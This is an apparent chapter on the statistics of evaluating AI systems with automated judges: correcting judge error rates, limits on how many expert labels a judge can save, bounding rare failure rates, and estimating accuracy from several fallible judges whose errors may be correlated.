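Suppose version A of the assistant fails in 4% of conversations and version B in 3%. The company measured its judge on version A, where it caught the usual 85% of failures and wrongly flagged the usual 3% of acceptable conversations. Version B writes in a different style, and the judge still catches 85% of its failures but wrongly flags 5% of its acceptable conversations. The judge will therefore flag about 6.3% of A's conversations and 7.4% of B's. If the company corrects both figures with the error rates measured on A, it estimates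 failure rates of 4.0% for A and 5.4% for B. With 10,000 conversations each, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 0.5 to 2.2 points in A's favor, although B fails less often.

The interval is narrow because the shared false-alarm rate cancels when the company subtracts one corrected rate from the other:

difference = (flagged rate of B − flagged rate of A) / J.

For a single version, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate made up 96% of the variance. When two versions are compared, this uncertainty drops out of the calculation, even if their false-alarm rates differ. Any difference between the rates stays in the estimate, and dividing by J magnifies it.

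Fiedler found such a reversal in real data from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam benchmark, on which the answer key gives each model's true accuracy. On the biology questions Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler had two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, grade both models' answers, then estimated the difference in several ways. Positive numbers favor Gemma 3:

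| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, twice the labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

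The raw verdicts gave the difference between the two models the wrong sign, and the shared correction made the error worse. The judges were much better at grading Qwen than Gemma 3. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, where the interval included zero. Separate calibration removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the sign right, but three of its four intervals lay entirely above the true difference. When J is this low, PPI++ relies almost wholly on the human labels. The four estimates probably shared many of those labels, so the misses shouldn't be counted as independent failures.

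Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. In biology this check detected a difference with both judges, since the intervals excluded zero. In mathematics the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction was still badly off. The two models were almost equally accurate (a gap of 0.3 points), yet under the shared correction Gemma 3 appeared 8.9 points worse with one judge and 5.7 points worse with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ with separate calibration missed the true gap by 1.2 points with one judge and 1.1 with the other, and both of its intervals included the true gap. An interval for the difference in J that includes zero may only mean that the calibration set is too small to detect the difference.

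Checking whether two systems can share a calibration set also requires much of the labeling that sharing would avoid, because the company has to label outputs from both. Fiedler suggests that evaluators can benefit from sharing once they have established that a judge is stable across a particular group of models, but that result wouldn't cover a new model.

Judges can err differently on different systems because they grade against their own answers, including the wrong ones, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) explain in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. For example, a judge might know the answers to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and be wrong about the other 20. Model A answers those 80 and five others correctly, and model B answers those 80 and ten others correctly. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks the models' correct answers as mistakes and their wrong answers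 as correct. Model A is 85% accurate and scores 95%, while model B is 90% accurate and scores 90%. On yes-or-no questions, whenever models are right on everything the judge gets right and on some other questions too, the judge will rank them in reverse. Real models don't fit this pattern perfectly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking changed substantially.

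### How many labels a judge can save

A judge's contribution is limited even when each system has its own calibration set. Dorner and colleagues ask how many expert labels a set of judge verdicts is worth. They assume that experts label a random sample, that both experts and judge give yes-or-no verdicts, and that the evaluator wants an unbiased estimate of one system's average score without assuming anything about how the judge errs on that system.

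Under these conditions they prove that no method is more precise than optimally tuned PPI++. However many verdicts the judge supplies, they can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Their main theorem concerns a judge that is right no more often than the system it judges. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore at best double the effective number of labels, so an evaluator still needs at least half the labels that a purely human evaluation would take.

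When failures are rare, ρ² is roughly the sensitivity multiplied by the share of flags that are correct. The theorem's condition means the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system has failures. A judge that catches every failure but also raises as many false alarms as there are failures only just meets this condition. Its sensitivity is 1 and half its flags are correct, so ρ² is about 0.5.

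The support assistant meets the theorem's condition. If its true failure rate is 1.2%, it succeeds in 98.8% of conversations, while the judge agrees with the experts on 96.9%. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert labels is 0.21, so using the judge can increase the effective number of labels by a factor of at most 1.27. With the company's 10,000 verdicts, 500 random expert labels give about as much precision as 630 would alone.

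A judge can agree with experts almost all the time and still not reduce the number of expert labels needed. If an assistant fails in 1% of conversations and a judge flags 1% at random, the judge agrees with the experts 98% of the time and has no overall bias, but its verdicts don't save any labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every level of agreement from 50% up to just under 100%.

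They also calculated the largest possible saving on real benchmarks. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the factor stayed below two, often far below, except when these models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 judging six models on MT-Bench, the factor came close to two in some cases but never reached it. All of these models are old, but that matters little for the theorem, which concerns the judge's ability relative to the system being judged, not how good either is.

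Evaluators can exceed the limit when its assumptions don't hold. When checking an answer is much easier than producing it, the judge may make far fewer mistakes than the system. If it makes half as many, the limit rises from two to four. A company may also use a strong model to judge a cheap one. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped on MMLU, but the factor stayed below two for a system stronger than the judge. The factor also stayed below two in nearly all of Dorner and colleagues' tests of leading models when they divided the items into groups before sampling.

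The limit doesn't apply to an evaluator who already knows the judge's error rates. If the company knew the 85% and the 3% for certain, its 10,000 verdicts alone would be as precise as about 2,100 random expert labels. Shared calibration could similarly reduce the number of expert labels needed, but only if the judge errs on the new system exactly as it did on the old one. On MMLU-Pro biology, Mistral Large's J fell from 0.38 on one model to 0.09 on the next.

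## Measuring rare failures

The support assistant's launch rule allows up to one failure in 40 conversations. Safety requirements are often much stricter. When failures are rare enough, even a judge with a very low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones.

Suppose a company collects one million responses from a chatbot, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) break a safety rule. The company's judge catches 90% of the failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable responses (its false-alarm rate), so it classifies about 99.9% of all responses correctly. It flags 1,899 responses, of which 900 are failures and 999 are acceptable. The flagged rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true rate, and more than half of the flags are wrong.

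The Rogan–Gladen correction would turn the 0.19% back into 0.1% if the company knew the judge's error rates exactly. But say the company estimated the false-alarm rate from 10,000 responses that experts had labeled acceptable, and the judge wrongly flagged ten of them. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate then runs from 0.054% to 0.18%, and the corrected failure rate could be anything from under 0.01% (less than one response in 10,000) to about 0.15% (one in 700).

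### The rule of three

Even a judge with no false alarms in its calibration set has an uncertain false-alarm rate, and there is a quick way to calculate how high it could be. If an event has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n trials without the event,

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n.

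This is the rule of three, which gives a one-sided bound. In a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, the 3 becomes 3.7.

The judge's false-alarm rate has to be below 0.01% for false alarms to number no more than about a tenth of the chatbot's failures. Showing this takes 30,000 acceptable responses (3/0.0001) without a single false alarm. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 47,000 responses, and two raise it to about 63,000. The judge's true false-alarm rate also has to be well below 0.01% for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 0.005%, the judge will pass the 30,000-response test only 22% of the time.

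The 30,000 must also be independent, so a hundred responses to each of 300 prompts would give much weaker evidence.

### Reviewing every flag, then sampling the rest

Only a flagged response can be a false alarm, so experts can find every false alarm in the batch of one million by reading the 1,899 flagged responses. They confirm 900 failures and clear the other 999 responses, so the company no longer has to correct for the judge's false alarms.

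The experts can still make mistakes. If they wrongly uphold 5% of the false alarms, they add about 50 failures to the count and raise the rate by 0.005 percentage points. As in a label audit, they should work blind, with some unflagged responses mixed in.

This first stage can't find the 100 failures that the judge missed. They are among the 998,101 unflagged responses, so in the second stage, experts read a sample of those.

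Suppose the experts read 3,000 unflagged responses at random and find no failures. By the rule of three, the miss rate (the share of unflagged responses that are failures) could still be as high as 0.1%. That is as large as the failure rate the company set out to measure, and would mean about 1,000 missed failures on top of the 900 confirmed ones. The company can conclude only that between 0.09% and 0.19% of the batch are failures. A clean sample of this size is also weak evidence that the judge misses few failures. It would occur 74% of the time if the batch contained 100 misses, and 22% of the time even if it contained 500, which would put the judge's sensitivity at only 64%.

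A sample of 30,000 would contain about three of the misses. The estimate would then be about 1,000 failures, with a 95% interval for the batch of roughly 0.092% to 0.119%. If the experts had labeled the same number of responses at random, without using the judge, they would have found about 32 failures, and the interval would run from about 0.07% to 0.14%. The two-stage design therefore gives a much narrower interval for the same amount of labeling. Dorner and colleagues' proof that a judge can at best double the effective number of labels doesn't apply here, because it assumes that experts label a random sample, and in this design the judge's verdicts determine which responses they read.

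### Random samples and weighted samples

Reading 30,000 responses to find three failures that the judge missed is slow, so evaluators often look where misses are more likely. They might read responses that a second judge flagged under a looser rubric, that users complained about, or that the first judge scored just below the threshold for a flag.

Suppose a second judge marks 20,000 of the unflagged responses as suspicious, and these include 80 of the 100 misses. Experts read 2,000 of the suspicious responses and 1,000 of the others. They can expect to find about eight misses among the suspicious responses. Since they read one in ten of those, they multiply by ten and estimate about 80 misses. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged responses would most likely have contained no misses.

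However, the weighted sample gives a worse guarantee. The experts read only 1,000 of the 978,101 unsuspicious responses, so even if those 1,000 are all clean, the group could contain about 2,900 misses. The upper bound from the random sample was about 1,000. The estimate is also unstable, because in about one sample in 50 the experts will find a miss among the unsuspicious responses. That miss will count as 978 and roughly double the estimated failure rate.

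Weighted sampling is better for finding the kinds of misses the evaluator expects and for estimating how many there are. Random sampling protects better against kinds that nobody thought of. A company can split its budget between the two.

### Learning where a model fails

The same idea can also reduce the number of responses a company has to generate. Kim and colleagues aim at "five-nines" (99.999%) reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Estimating a failure rate that low, with a standard error one-tenth the size of the rate, takes about ten million random tests. Their method needs far fewer when failures are concentrated in a few kinds of question.

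They tested three small models on arithmetic problem templates, each of which produces about 100,000 questions by varying the names and numbers. The failures were often highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, one of the fractions can take 31 values, but 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when it was 2/7. The model would work out that there were 84 golf balls and then give two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

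The search for such patterns uses the cross-entropy method. This procedure first runs a batch of questions, choosing every value equally often. It then calculates how often each value appears among the questions the model got wrong, and moves its sampling frequencies a tenth of the way toward those shares. After ten rounds, it mostly samples the values that lead to wrong answers. Kim and colleagues then mix in 10% to 50% uniform sampling so that every question can still be selected.

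The failure rate in this sample is far too high, so each failure has to be reweighted:

weight = probability of the question under uniform sampling / probability under the learned sampling.

If the learned sampling uses 2/7 in half of the questions instead of one in 31, each failure with that fraction gets a weight of 0.065. The other 30 fractions share the remaining half, so each failure with one of them gets a weight of 1.9. The sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of questions is an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate. This method, called importance sampling, remains unbiased even if the learning stage found the wrong pattern, but the estimate will then be less precise.

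The reported savings vary enormously. These figures show how many times more questions uniform sampling needed for an interval of the same width, with 10% uniform sampling mixed in. A question counts as a failure when the most common of several answers from the model is wrong:

| Model and problem | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, harvesting fruit | 1.06 | 2.75 | 156.22 |
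| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fish lengths | 3.68 | 6.50 | 16.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popping corn | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 156-fold saving comes from one model on one problem with a 16-answer vote, and it falls to 85-fold when the uniform share rises from 10% to 30%. Voting helps because it removes occasional slips and leaves the errors a model makes consistently. A customer who receives a single answer gets the slips too, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less effective without a vote. The method saved nothing on the popcorn problem, where failures were more common and more spread out.

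The savings are also the best Kim and colleagues found after trying many combinations of sample sizes, and an evaluator starting on a new model wouldn't know which combination to use. To check the intervals, the researchers repeated each estimate on 100 separate samples and kept only settings where the 99% intervals contained the true rate at least 98 times.

Despite the paper's title, the lowest nonzero failure rate it measured was 0.017%, which is 17 times the five-nines level. Several models never failed on some problems, and in those cases the paper gives an upper bound of 0.00053% on the failure rate, based on a million draws from stored answers. This is the rule of three again, with 5.3 in place of 3 because the paper uses a two-sided 99% interval.

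### When a judge replaces the answer key

The method requires an exact answer key, which here comes from a formula, and a known population of inputs. A chatbot's developer rarely has either. Kim and colleagues can calculate the weights because they defined the population themselves, as every question from a template with equal probability. Nobody has a complete list of what customers will type, with a probability for each entry. Bishop and Povyakalo address part of this problem in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, which gives a bound for systems whose mix of inputs in use differs from the mix in testing.

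Losing the answer key causes a less obvious problem. Suppose 1% of questions are of a failure-prone kind, the model fails on 2.5% of those, and it never fails on the rest. The true failure rate is 0.025%. The learned sampling draws 90,000 questions from the failure-prone kind and 10,000 from the others, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-alarm rate grades the answers:

| | Real failures | False alarms, failure-prone questions | False alarms, other questions |
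|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 2,025 | 88 | 10 |
| Weight of each flag | 0.011 | 0.011 | 9.9 |
| Weighted total | 22.5 | 1.0 | 99 |

The weighted total is 122.5 failures per 100,000 questions, or 0.12%, about five times the true rate. Anyone who looked through the flags would still think the judge was doing well, because more than 95% of them are correct. Nearly all of the error comes from ten false alarms on questions that the method rarely asks, each of which is weighted as almost ten failures. Reweighting can't remove this error, because it recovers the rate at which the judge would flag questions in the whole population.

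The judge's mistakes can also distort the learning stage. If the judge wrongly flags correct answers that contain some unusual phrase, the method will increasingly favor questions that produce the phrase, and will end up finding the judge's errors instead of the model's. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, it never flags the questions that cause that failure, and the method favors them less.

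Having experts review every flagged response works here too. In the example, they would read 2,123 responses and remove the 98 false alarms, leaving an estimate of 0.0225%. They would still have to sample the unflagged responses for misses, and a miss on a rarely asked question would carry the same large weight.

### What testing alone can demonstrate

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants encountered the limits of testing decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours between failures. A tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

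Some researchers hoped to avoid the wait by recording how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

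Butler and Finelli did find an exception for software that receives only one input a day in service but that testers can run in a tenth of a second, which would need only 1.3 years of testing. A chatbot is a little like this, because a developer can run many conversations at once instead of waiting for customers to start them. But they add that testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it.

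Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should conclude from a perfect record. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the system run for a time t₀ without failing, then

probability of a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without a failure before giving it even odds of lasting a billion more.

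Other evidence adds only limited confidence. If a company's development method has produced ten highly reliable products out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will be as good. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such a record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either does alone, but not dramatically more. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

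Looking back on the 1993 paper after about 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They deny that the paper set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, as many readers had thought. They also observe that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, which shifts the doubt to whether the test harness and the oracle can be trusted.

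The upper bound on a failure rate depends on the share of failures the judge catches. If a judge flags none of 30,000 responses, the rule of three puts the flagged rate below 0.01%. If the judge catches 90% of failures, the failure rate is below about 0.011%. If it catches only 20%, about the share of defects that Lumivate's judge caught in its ordering agent, the bound is 0.05%.

### Starting from partial beliefs

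All these calculations either ignore what the tester knew beforehand or assume the tester knew nothing. Bayesian methods can use earlier evidence, but they normally require a full prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. With few or no failures in the test, the answer depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, which hardly anyone can justify.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires less than a full prior distribution. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), the assessor states only how confident she is, before the road test, that the car has met an engineering goal. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement. The method finds the one that leaves her least confident after the test, so any claim supported under that prior is also supported under all the others.

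When the test has no failures, the worst prior puts all the probability on two values. One is the goal itself, the worst rate that still counts as meeting it, and the other is a rate just above the one she wants to claim. This gives the number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence:

tests needed ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Here θ is her prior confidence in the goal, ε is the goal, p is the failure rate she wants to claim, and 19 is 0.95/0.05. Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the claim that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, with a goal a hundred times safer. The last column applies the same formula to a chatbot, with a claimed failure rate of 0.01% and a goal of 0.0001%:

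| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a death | Responses without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 |
| 50% | 273 million | 29,700 |
| 10% | 476 million | 51,900 |
| Not used (rule of three) | 275 million | 30,000 |

An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand needs only a quarter of the usual testing, while one who is 10% confident needs much more than usual. The reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior confidence, so that confidence needs evidence. For a car, Zhao and colleagues suggest simple backup systems that engineers can verify separately. A chatbot's developer might point to a filter in ordinary code that blocks account numbers from leaving the system, but that filter is not evidence that the chatbot avoids bad medical advice. Failure-free testing, however long, can't support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no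 belief about rates below it.

A result based on the worst prior for one claim may not be cautious for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the worst prior for the claim that software will get through its next m uses without failing, and it differs from the worst prior for a bound on the failure rate. An assessor who changes the claim therefore has to redo the calculation.

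The basic version also assumes that the tests are independent, and Salako and Muhammad point to earlier results in which small departures from independence changed the conclusions considerably. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop the assumption and derive conservative bounds that account for the assessor's doubts about independence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who use sets of priors to assess language models, keep the assumption and limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session with no memory, which excludes agents and long conversations.

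### Interpreting a rate of 99.9441%

Developers now publish safety rates high enough for these measurement problems to matter. Kim and colleagues quote a no-violation rate of 99.9441% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on internal safety benchmarks, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. They note that the remaining 0.0559% means over 500 failures per million queries.

That conversion assumes that every verdict was right and that the benchmark's prompts resemble ordinary queries. If the 0.0559% is an unreviewed flagged rate, the true rate on the same prompts depends on the judge. These are the results for some hypothetical judges:

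| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True violations per million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 559 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 510 |
| 90% | 0.05% | 66 |
| 50% | 0% | 1,118 |
| 20% | 0% | 2,795 |

The published rate is consistent with all five rows, even though the highest result is about 40 times the lowest. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would be excellent by ordinary standards, but its false alarms would account for nearly all of the reported violations.

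The four decimal places also don't show how large the test was. A score of 99.9441% could come from one violation in 1,789 responses or from 559 in a million. The 95% interval for the violation rate runs from about 0.001% to 0.31% in the first case and from 0.051% to 0.061% in the second.

To interpret a figure like this, a reader would need the following evidence:

| Evidence | Why it matters |
|---|---|
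| The number of responses and of violations | It determines the sampling error |
| The definition of a violation and the source of the prompts | They determine which failures and which uses the rate covers |
| The judge's false alarms, as a count out of a stated number of acceptable responses | "No false alarms" in 300 responses is compatible with a rate of 1%, or 10,000 per million |
| Whether people reviewed every flag, and how many they overturned | Review can remove the false alarms from the count |
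| The number of unflagged responses that people read, how they chose them, and how many violations they found | This is the main evidence about misses |
| The number of responses without a usable verdict | Losing 0.06% of responses could hide as many violations as the test reported |
| The judge's version and prompt, and which model's outputs its error rates came from | Error rates can change with any of these |

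The fifth item takes the most work. People would have to read about 10,700 randomly chosen unflagged responses and find no violations to show with 95% confidence that missed violations would raise the reported 0.0559% by no more than half.

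## Working without a trusted answer key

Every method so far has relied on reviewers whose verdicts can be treated as correct, at least on a few hundred items. A company may not have such reviewers, because specialists can be too expensive and some systems now do work that nobody available can mark. It can still compare the verdicts of several fallible judges. The pattern of their agreements and disagreements is surprisingly informative, provided the judges make their mistakes independently.

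### Estimating the judges and the truth together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied patient records, where an entry can be wrong and the patient's true response is unavailable. Their method estimates each observer's error rates by treating the truth as a hidden category, or latent class. In its standard form, it assumes that errors are independent given the truth. For example, if Judge A misses a real failure, that must not make Judge B more likely to miss it too.

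Suppose three judges grade 1,000 of the support assistant's hardest conversations. There are eight possible patterns of flags:

| Judges that flag | Conversations | Chance of failure, first round | Chance of failure, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 73 | 99% | 99% |
| A and B | 91 | 82% | 79% |
| A and C | 21 | 83% | 86% |
| B and C | 17 | 59% | 47% |
| A only | 75 | 13% | 24% |
| B only | 179 | 4% | 4% |
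| C only | 29 | 5% | 7% |
| None | 515 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The calculation can start by treating the majority vote as the truth, which classifies 202 conversations as failures. Judge A flagged 185 of those (92%) and 75 of the other 798 (9%). Counting B's and C's flags the same way gives their provisional error rates.

Those error rates can then be used to calculate how likely each conversation is to be a failure. Only B and C flagged 17 of the conversations. The probability that a conversation is a failure and gets this pattern of flags is 0.202 × 0.084 × 0.896 × 0.550 = 0.0084 (the failure rate, then A missing it, B catching it and C catching it). The probability that a conversation is acceptable and gets the same pattern is 0.798 × 0.906 × 0.224 × 0.0363 = 0.0059. The chance that each of the 17 is a failure is therefore 0.0084 / (0.0084 + 0.0059), or 59%.

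The algorithm then recalculates the error rates, counting each of those 17 conversations as 0.59 of a failure, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing much. Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure". The documentation for one software version, Toloka's *DawidSkene*, calls estimating the labels the E-step and estimating the error rates the M-step.

| Estimate | Majority vote as truth | One round later | Final |
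|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 20.2% | 19.4% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity of A, B, C | 92%, 90%, 55% | 90%, 85%, 52% | 90%, 80%, 50% |
| False-alarm rate of A, B, C | 9%, 22%, 4% | 11%, 24%, 5% | 10%, 25%, 5% |

The majority vote flattered Judge B, because B helped to decide what counted as true. By the end, the method overrules the majority on the 17 conversations, since A is the most accurate judge and A accepted them. (The counts in the example follow exactly from the final values. Real counts would add sampling error.)

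Three judges are just enough to estimate error rates without an answer key. The counts of their eight possible verdict combinations have a known total, so they supply seven independent numbers for seven unknowns: the failure rate and two error rates for each judge. A mirror-image solution also fits, in which failures and acceptable conversations swap places and every judge is worse than chance. The evaluator has to rule that out by assumption. The method also assumes that every conversation has one true verdict, which isn't so for the borderline items that Guerdan and colleagues studied.

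*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) confirms that three verdicts per item are enough if they are independent given the truth. Running one judge three times may not substitute for using three judges, because judges tend to repeat their mistakes. The paper therefore proposes a model for correlated repeats.

### Two judges and two kinds of conversation

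With only two judges, one batch gives three independent numbers, too few to estimate five unknowns. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that adding a second population solves this problem if the two populations have different disease rates. The second population adds three more numbers but only one more unknown, its disease rate.

| Judges | Batches | Independent numbers | Unknowns |
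|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The company could use billing disputes as one population and delivery questions as the other. Here are the verdicts of two judges on 10,000 of each:

| | Billing disputes | Delivery questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag | 1,202 | 134 |
| Only the first flags | 738 | 330 |
| Only the second flags | 598 | 496 |
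| Neither flags | 7,462 | 9,040 |

The first judge flags 19.4% of billing disputes and 4.6% of delivery questions, a difference of 14.8 points. For the second judge, the difference is 11.7 points. By the observation equation, each difference equals the judge's Youden's J multiplied by the same gap in true failure rates, so the first judge's J is 1.26 times the second's. The judges also flag the same conversations more often than two unrelated judges would. In each batch, this excess equals θ(1 − θ) × J₁ × J₂, where θ is the batch's failure rate. Together, these facts determine the failure rates and both judges' accuracy. The failure rates are 20% for billing disputes and 2% for delivery questions. The first judge has the usual 85% sensitivity and 3% false-alarm rate, and the second has 70% and 5%.

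If the two failure rates had been equal, the second table would have added no information to the first. When the rates are close but not equal, small sampling errors greatly change the answer.

Each judge must also have the same error rates in both populations. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), a veterinary paper, lists this among the assumptions of what it calls the Hui–Walter paradigm. Suppose the first judge actually catches 65% of billing failures and 90% of delivery failures. The equations still have a solution, but it puts the failure rate for delivery questions at 2.9% instead of 2.0%, wrongly placing it above the launch limit. Six unknowns fit six numbers exactly, so the data give no sign that the assumption is false. A third batch would leave two extra numbers for checking the fit.

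Using two versions of the assistant as the two populations carries the same risk as sharing one calibration set between them, because the judge's error rates may differ between the versions. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates on one agent can't in general be applied to another.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tried the Hui–Walter method on classifiers whose true results were known. On adult income data, it divided people by sex and trained two kinds of model on different columns. The interval for the share of high earners contained the true figure for men and came within 0.7 percentage points of it for women. In another test, the true rates were outside the intervals for both populations.

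### Three judges with one blind spot

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail with language models. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 conversations, 400 (4%) are failures. In 300 of these failures, the assistant politely gives out another customer's details, and all three judges accept these messages. Each judge catches 90% of the other 100 failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable conversations.

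Any two of these judges agree on 99.6% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.81. The Dawid–Skene method gives this result:

| | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Each judge's sensitivity | 90% | 23% |
| Each judge's false-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The company would launch an assistant that fails more often than the rule allows. The method has found the group of conversations that the judges treat differently from the rest, and nothing in the verdicts shows that this group leaves out some failures.

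Adding a better judge doesn't help. Suppose a fourth judge has no blind spot and catches 90% of all failures. It flags about 270 of the polite failures, but no other judge flags them, so the method counts those flags as false alarms. The fourth judge then appears to have a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, 28 times that of the other judges, even though it is the only good one. The model still fits the data perfectly, even with more independent numbers than unknowns, so a test of fit would not detect the error.

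When two observers share errors, they typically look more accurate than they are, and an independent third observer looks less accurate. Epidemiologists know this effect well. Torrance's 1994 master's thesis, *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, covers what happens when misclassification errors depend on one another.

### How much language models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

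The usual way to express the cost of this overlap is an effective number of judges. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent judges nine models from seven families are worth. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

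Kohli also ran the Dawid–Skene method on the verdicts. It was right on 70.7% of these items, slightly worse than a simple majority vote (72.0%). On another dataset it was slightly better than the vote (89.5% against 88.7%). On three of the four datasets the best single judge beat every method of combining the judges' verdicts, but the company would need labels to know which judge that was.

Those sentences were chosen to include many that people disagree on, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. The correlation was lower on sentences where at least 80% of people gave the same label, but the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

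Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models on choosing the better of two answers. These are some of their results on 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
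| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading judges came from different companies, yet they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In the last row, the most independent panel was less accurate than these three, so choosing a panel by its effective number can reduce accuracy.

Wrong reference labels could explain part of the trio's correlation. If three judges each err independently on 4% of pairs, and 4% of the labels are wrong, each judge will appear to be 92% accurate and their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.46, because judges who are right are all marked wrong when the label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues reversed some labels at random and found little change in the correlation, but they used a panel of weak judges, for which the effect is much smaller. The same doubt applies to the multiple-choice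 results. It makes the 0.56 figure uncertain, but it doesn't justify assuming that the judges' errors are independent.

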